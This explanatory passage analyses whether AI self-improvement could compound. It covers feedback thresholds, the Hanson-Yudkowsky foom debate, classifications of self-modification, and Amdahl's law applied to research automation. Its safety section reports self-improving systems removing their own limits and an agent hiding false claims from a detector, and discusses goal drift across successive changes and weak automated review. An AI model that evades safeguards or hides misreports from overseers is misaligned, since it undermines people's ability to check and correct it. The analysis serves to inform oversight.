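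Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research. With R at 1.08 and a delay of six months, a small gain can grow by at most about 8% per cycle, or 17% a year, however much compute the laboratory has. More compute can speed up progress in this model without changing R. Rapid progress therefore doesn't by itself show that improvements are sustaining themselves, and a laboratory could cross the threshold without any visible jump.

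A period of acceleration can be short. In the main scenarios, progress gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current research paradigm, which eventually pushes R below 1. A new idea on the scale of the transformer could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

Burtsev simulated how long AI would take to reach a level of broad competence and then a much higher one. Without feedback, the simulated AI took 24 years to reach the first level and 96 to reach the second. With weak feedback, R never exceeded 1, but the times fell to 21 and 74 years. With the strongest feedback, they fell to 4.5 and just under 5 years. These times are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose values that would produce different kinds of growth.

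Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none could alone, and measurements inside one company would miss this. Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit at one laboratory leads to 0.7 units there in the next cycle and 0.4 units at a competitor that learns from it. If both laboratories start with 1 unit, after one cycle each has 0.7 units from its own improvement and 0.4 from the other's, or 1.1 in total.

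### When revenue buys more compute

So far, compute has been held fixed. In practice, more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips, which can train more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the others. In the example that fades, the capability loop contributes 0.83, which is 0.17 below the threshold of 1. Suppose that a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.4%, that compute grows in step with revenue, and that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%. The revenue loop then adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which brings the total to 1.03. Compute no longer counts as an outside input, because the system's own earnings pay for it.

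Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy, where higher output pays for research in many fields. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as task automation advanced fast enough. The result shows how strongly the loops can reinforce each other, but the six-year figure assumes that trends continue far outside the observed range.

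The strength of the revenue loop is currently hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors have funded much of the spending, so compute has depended on expected revenue as well as actual sales. The loop is also slow. A laboratory can use a better model for research almost immediately, while a new data centre can take years to build. Local opposition can also stop construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

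## What the distinction settles in the debate over self-modifying AI

Long before anyone could measure these loops, people argued about what would happen if an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the best-known exchange, most of which took place on a shared blog in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. Much of their disagreement concerns which parts of a system change when it improves.

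### Classifying self-improvement

Yudkowsky distinguished five levels:

- The object level is a particular problem, such as building a bridge.
- Knowledge helps to solve the problem. An example is knowing how gravity works.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to discover things, such as the scientific method.
- The cognitive level is the brain's circuitry, or the algorithms an AI thinks with.
- The metacognitive level is the process that built the cognitive level. For people this was natural selection, and for an AI it is at first the programmers.

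Writing a chess program is an ordinary object-level problem for an advanced AI. A request for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories looks similar, but if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one in itself. It would then be doing for itself what natural selection did for people. Yudkowsky reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this kind of change. Farming and science don't qualify because they left the human brain almost unchanged.

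Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts software that changes itself into three classes. Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. Self-improvement, which includes genetic algorithms, makes the program better but leaves its basic algorithm in place, and the returns soon diminish. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to get better at improving itself, and the system can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one several times. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of this third class in 2015.

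Yampolskiy would count designing a faster type of memory as recursive improvement, but not buying more memory, because that doesn't make the system better at improving itself. This is close to the distinction between resource-driven improvement and method change.

Yampolskiy also suggests that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns. This makes the definition too strong to be useful in an argument about an intelligence explosion, because it assumes the conclusion. One of Yampolskiy's examples shows that a program can improve the program that improves it and still stop getting better. A compiler that optimises its own source code might become 20% faster in the first round and 3% faster in the second, for a total of about 24%, and gain nothing after a few more rounds.

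A more recent classification avoids this problem by using two axes that do not depend on speed. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its parameters, its evaluator or the research process itself. The second is how much of the loop runs without people. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, instead separates hardware, learning, code and goals. Treating goals and evaluators as separate targets of change helps in thinking about safety, because a system can become much more capable without either changing.

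The table applies these ideas to the mechanisms explained so far. The Yampolskiy column involves some judgement, because most of the systems are newer than the classification.

| Mechanism | What improves | What stays fixed | Yampolskiy's class | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text and compute | A model's parameters | Training procedure | Not recursive (extra resources) | Choose the method and pay for the resources |
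| AlphaZero's self-play | The player and its training games | Search and training procedures | Self-improvement | Supply the rules and the design |
| Architecture search | The design of another model | Search program, search space, evaluator | Self-improvement | Choose the operations and the test |
| VeLO | The rule for updating other models | The procedure that trained VeLO | Self-improvement | Choose the tasks and the design |
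| Optimisers that train one another | The optimisers | Their architecture, tasks and comparison rules | Borderline | Set up the population |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the part that proposes changes | Language model and evaluator | Borderline | Choose the tasks and the model |
| AI agents at Anthropic | The code and experiments behind the next model | Nothing permanently | Indirectly recursive, at most | Choose most directions and review results |

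### The borderline cases

Hyperagents is the hardest system to classify. The transfer tests are good evidence that the part proposing changes got better at its job, which sounds like an improvement in the ability to improve. But most of the reasoning came from the language model, which never changed. On Yudkowsky's levels, a scaffold is more like the scientific method than like brain circuitry. Yudkowsky compares this to telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment, which wouldn't get them very far. STOP's results fit this comparison well, since the same self-improvement loop improved results with GPT-4 but worsened them with the weaker GPT-3.5.

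Claude agents at Anthropic help to write training code for a later Claude. Whether this is self-improvement depends on what "self" means, because the later model has new parameters and may have a different architecture. Yampolskiy noticed the same problem with recursive systems, which might replace most of their code in each generation. The suggested solution is to think of the system as building a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. On this view, work on a successor can count as self-improvement. Yampolskiy calls the process indirect when people and AI do the work together, and doubts that it is self-improvement while the people stay the same.

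Modern AI also differs from the kind that Yudkowsky had in mind, which would understand its own source code and rewrite it. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and most of the model's abilities lie in parameters that nobody can read like a program. To improve its "cognitive algorithms", an AI system would usually have to train a new model, which takes chips, data and often months. It could rewrite a scaffold in minutes, but scaffolds depend heavily on the model underneath.

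### Why feedback might stall or explode

Yudkowsky's argument can be divided into five steps:

1. In the past, the process making improvements hardly changed while its products got better. Natural selection produced brains, and people with much the same brains produced science and industry.
2. Progress under these nearly constant processes didn't slow down.
3. An AI that can redesign its own algorithms would feed its improvements back into the process that makes them.
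4. Feedback of this kind usually either dies out or grows rapidly.
5. Only a narrow range of feedback would give progress at a speed that people could comfortably follow, so an AI is unlikely to be in that range.

The evidence for the second step comes partly from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the later stages of human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. Yudkowsky infers that evolution had not reached diminishing returns in improving brains by the time it produced human intelligence.

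For the third step, Yudkowsky compares spending a bond's interest with reinvesting it. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year, an investor who spends the interest will have received $500 after 50 years. An investor who can reinvest every payment in more bonds at the same rate will have gained about $11,600. The total grows in proportion to time when the interest is spent, and in proportion to what has already accumulated when it is reinvested.

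The fourth step uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.9994 new neutrons, and grows if each produces 1.0006. Although these averages are almost the same, after 10,000 rounds the first reaction has shrunk to about 0.25% of its starting size and the second has grown about 400-fold.

EURISKO is Yudkowsky's example of a self-improving program that stalled. He expected programmers to have to push an AI along until it was good enough at AI design for its improvements to sustain further improvement. After that, he thought, it could become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. The word "foom" in the book's title refers to this scenario.

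The first three steps reasonably describe what could be new, although the second is weaker for technology than for brains. Human knowledge did not grow with constant inputs, since the number of people working on it and their equipment also grew. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this, and in a postscript doubts whether knowledge itself, as opposed to production, has grown exponentially.

The fifth step is the most doubtful, because the size of the "narrow range" depends on how much improvement one is talking about. In the model of feedback from Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − k) times as long as the one before, where k is the total elasticity. If the first doubling takes a year, the nth takes

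2^((n − 1)(1 − k)) years

Suppose "a pace people could follow" means that the last doubling takes between a week and ten years. The table shows which values of k give such a pace.

| Total improvement | Values of k that keep the last doubling between a week and ten years |
|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 0.63 to 1.63 |
| 60 doublings (about a billion billionfold) | 0.94 to 1.10 |

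The range is wide over a thousandfold improvement. In Chan and colleagues' average estimate, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to a k of about 1.4. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take about a month, which is very fast but not a matter of hours. The range is narrow over 60 doublings, roughly the growth that Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario required. But k would probably not stay the same over that much improvement, because bottlenecks and physical limits would reduce it.

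Yudkowsky did not claim that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to argue that the range is narrow, because knowing which outcomes are unlikely requires at least a rough idea of the equation.

### Hanson's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Hanson's main objection is that useful systems rarely come from a few brilliant insights. He argues that tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In 1962, for example, Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. If mutually improving tools could produce an explosion, Engelbart's team seems like an excellent place for one to have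 started.

Hanson makes a similar argument about cities. New York is extremely valuable because of how its people and businesses fit together, but nobody could use a grand theory of cities to suddenly design a far better city. Minds also have many parts that depend on one another, so Hanson expects them to improve gradually.

Hanson also argues from history. He counts only three occasions in the last few million years when overall growth sped up suddenly and stayed faster: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors came and went without doing this. An AI's ability to change its own design would be one more factor, so it is unlikely to cause another lasting speedup unless there is some special reason to expect one.

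Yudkowsky thinks self-modifying AI differs from Engelbart's tools, which did not change their users' brains, so only a small part of the improvement fed back into toolmaking. Economic history contains no case of a mind redesigning its own algorithms, so a theory based on it may leave out the most important feedback loop. Hanson replies that one can describe almost anything as completely new or as another example of something familiar. He prefers concepts that economists have tested on other kinds of growth, at least until AI systems show substantial growth of their own.

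Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about how much room for improvement there is. Yudkowsky points to obvious flaws in human thinking, such as the time scientists spend on false leads and silly ideas, and estimates that correcting them could speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answers that a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. His reply seems right, because better designs can exist without being easy to find.

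Later evidence favours Hanson on several points. AI has improved through many changes to data, optimisers, chips and software, and in Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better text contributed more than better recipes. Yudkowsky had expected intelligence to depend mostly on architecture, and architecture to depend mostly on deep insights. The transformer is the best example in his favour, but it came from researchers at a large company, soon spread to others, and didn't let one small project overtake the world.

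Hanson's reply is less about speed than about where the improvements come from. If progress needs thousands of small insights, many copies of an AI system could supply them. A laboratory would then have its own large community of tool builders and wouldn't have to wait for outside users and competitors. Yudkowsky also said that the argument didn't require a one-week explosion and would still matter if the process took two years. Rapid progress at several laboratories using huge data centres would fit neither man's original picture very well.

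### "It is only search and scaling"

A more recent argument against an intelligence explosion is based on how today's systems work. AlphaZero, architecture search and most coding agents run a procedure that people designed. They get better results by using more trials, data or compute, but those returns eventually diminish. On this argument, there is no reason to expect an explosion because the procedure does not improve itself.

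The description is largely accurate. Most of the systems in the table above keep an important part fixed, and progress stops when that part can produce nothing better. Even Hyperagents, which improved its own improvement procedure, levelled off.

The conclusion goes too far because it treats each loop as isolated. A fixed training procedure can produce a model that is good enough to suggest a better training procedure. More compute may therefore lead to a change in method even though it isn't one itself. STOP is a small example, since its loop began to work only with the more capable model. Yampolskiy is right that extra memory alone doesn't make a program better at improving itself, but an AI with more resources may become able to do a job it couldn't do before.

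Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a pile of uranium. Each piece behaves the same way in a small pile as in a large one, but adding enough uranium starts a chain reaction, so scale alone can push feedback over a threshold. The comparison shows that "it is only more of the same" isn't a sufficient reply, though it doesn't show that AI systems have such a threshold.

Improvement could also become dangerous without being recursive. Turchin accepts that each level of self-improvement has diminishing returns but argues that small gains at several levels could together produce a mild form of superintelligence. As an invented example, suppose that better hardware, better learning and better code each made a system five times as productive and then reached a limit. If these gains multiplied, the system would be 125 times as productive. But gains often overlap, as Patel and Han found for data and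 model recipes, so the real total could be much lower.

The argument works best as a prediction about a closed system, in which the language model, the evaluator, the search space and the compute are all fixed. Progress in such a system should level off, and so far it has. The whole field may still keep progressing, because laboratories keep changing all four. Whether AI systems can take over enough of those changes depends on the strength of feedback, and calling the systems "search" doesn't answer that question.

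### "Great ideas are rare"

Anthropic makes nearly the opposite argument. Great ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress between them is incremental. Researchers make something larger, find out what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work, so each person could direct much more of it. Progress should therefore speed up considerably even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well.

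This makes Hanson's point about small insights a reason to expect acceleration. It would also explain how progress at Anthropic could speed up while agents were still poor at inventing methods.

But rare ideas can still provide a large share of the progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' uncertain estimate, the transformer supplied most of the gain in efficiency, though it would have been much less valuable without years of incremental work to train it at scale. So we can't tell how much great ideas matter from how often researchers have them. Anthropic seems to accept this when it describes how progress might stall, saying that getting past a limit in the current approach could require a replacement for the transformer.

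There is also a gap between "faster" and "compounding". Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if people kept the small share of the work that involves setting directions. Suppose AI makes part of the research process s times as fast and does nothing for the remaining share, h. The whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a computer.

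| Share that AI does not speed up | Rest becomes 10 times as fast | Rest takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |

If choosing research directions takes 5% of the time and AI never helps with it, research can speed up by at most a factor of 20. That would be an enormous change, but the speed would approach a limit instead of compounding indefinitely. To raise that limit, AI would have to get better at choosing directions or reduce the number of choices each advance requires. Anthropic thinks the first is possible and compares research judgement with other abilities models once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

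Choosing directions is only part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to its own code-review bottleneck, and its employees have come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue. Waiting for experiments is another part, because an agent that writes code in a minute may still have to wait a week for a training run.

The argument therefore depends on compute growing or becoming more productive. Barnett's finding that many innovations took little compute to develop gives some support to the second possibility, because better designed experiments might produce many more such ideas from the same chips. But limited compute might still leave laboratories with more promising ideas than they can test in large runs.

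Data is another constraint. A program can check mathematics and code, but the outcome of a research decision may take months to appear, and even then it may be unclear whether the decision was good or lucky. AI systems may therefore learn research judgement much more slowly than coding. Anthropic's claim that much of the work can be automated seems right, but its stronger claim about compounding depends on what happens to the rest of the work.

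### Which changes affect safety

What a system can change matters even without an intelligence explosion. A system could damage its own safeguards while improving slowly, and fast improvement wouldn't necessarily damage them. The table lists how each kind of change affects the goals people gave the system, the evaluator that scores it, and people's ability to review the result.

| Kind of change | Goals | Evaluator | Human review |
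|---|---|---|---|
| More compute or data for the same training procedure | Written objective stays the same | Stays the same, but a stronger model may find more flaws in it | Stays in place |
| Search over settings or architectures | Written objective stays the same | Stays the same | Usually easy to keep, since people can inspect the winning design |
| Learned optimiser | Written objective stays the same | Stays the same | Harder, because the update rule is itself a neural network |
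| Training on self-graded answers | Grading instructions stay the same | Changes along with the model | Needs an independent check |
| Agent rewriting its scaffold | Can change if the prompts are editable | Protected only if it is outside the editable code | Can lose logs or limits that people rely on |
| AI systems building a successor | New training can change the model's goals | AI may write or run parts of it | May be too slow to keep up |

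The first row is safer than the last, but it can still be unsafe. Training makes behaviour that scores well more likely rather than copying a written objective into the model, and a model can learn to score well for the wrong reasons. With more compute, the same training procedure may produce a model that is better at exploiting an old mistake in the evaluator. People therefore have to repeat their tests on the new model even if they haven't changed any code.

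Self-graded training creates a more direct problem because the model evaluates its own answers. If it scores a bad kind of answer highly, training produces more of those answers and may not make the model any better at recognizing that they are bad. In experiments by Pu, Weng and colleagues, even a small leak in an external filter widened the gap between the reward and true accuracy.

Changes to a scaffold are quick and usually readable, which makes them easier to review than changes to a model's parameters. But they can also remove or evade safeguards. STOP's improvers removed their own limits, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine hid its false claims from the detector meant to catch them.

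Yudkowsky worried most about systems that change themselves many times. In his default scenario, an AI improves itself haphazardly, and some of the improvements also change its values. Eventually the AI becomes capable enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, and the values it has by then become permanent. He thought a safe design would need a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive changes, and that testing alone would not be enough.

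Repeated changes are difficult because small risks accumulate. Suppose each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of shifting the system's goals without anyone noticing. After 100 changes, the chance that at least one has done so is about 1%. After 10,000 changes, it is 63%. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion changes, the risk per change would have to be about 1 in 100 billion.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that nobody corrects earlier mistakes. In real development, a later model might detect a problem that people had missed, or it might inherit the problem and pass it on in a form that is harder to see. Anthropic considers both outcomes possible if AI systems build their own successors. It also says that rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood over successive generations. Laboratories currently train far fewer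 than a billion new models, so they have time to examine each one, but they would have less time if development sped up.

AI research agents therefore put human review at risk more directly than any other safeguard. Anthropic already has Claude check proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective test, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Such checks are useful, but a reviewer from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code might share some of its blind spots. If people check only what the automated reviewer flags, they may also stop seeing the kinds of mistakes it misses.

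### What caused a doubling

Anthropic favours creating a way for laboratories to slow down or pause together, and says that a credible pause needs a clear trigger. An obvious trigger would be AI doubling the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that level, which illustrates how much would depend on the cause of the speed-up.

Suppose progress is now twice as fast as under the earlier trend. If AI caused the whole increase, progress without AI would still follow that trend, and AI would have doubled the pace. If something else caused part of the increase, AI's contribution would be smaller.

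| AI's share of the increase | Pace without AI | How many times faster AI makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% (METR's best guess) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

By METR's best guess, a rule that applies only when AI itself doubles the pace of progress would not yet apply. The measured pace is uncertain enough, however, that the rule might already apply. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the lower end of METR's main confidence interval, 1.5, would mean that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.4. The upper end, 2.8, would mean a factor of 2.1, which is over the threshold. AI's share of the increase is also uncertain, since METR's figure for it is a judgement.

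Compute is the most important alternative explanation. If a laboratory doubled its pace only by buying chips faster, its research agents might not have become any more useful, and the faster progress would be weak evidence of feedback. METR is confident that this isn't what happened at Anthropic. In future the revenue loop may make the two causes harder to separate, because progress could be attributed to compute even though better AI helped to pay for the chips. An agent that makes training code more efficient creates a similar problem, since the laboratory can use the saved compute for more experiments.

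The right rule also depends on what it is meant to prevent. Finding out whether AI progress is becoming self-sustaining requires estimating how much of the acceleration comes from AI. But faster releases leave testers less time with each new model whatever the cause, so a rule meant to protect their work could use the total pace of progress without estimating AI's share.
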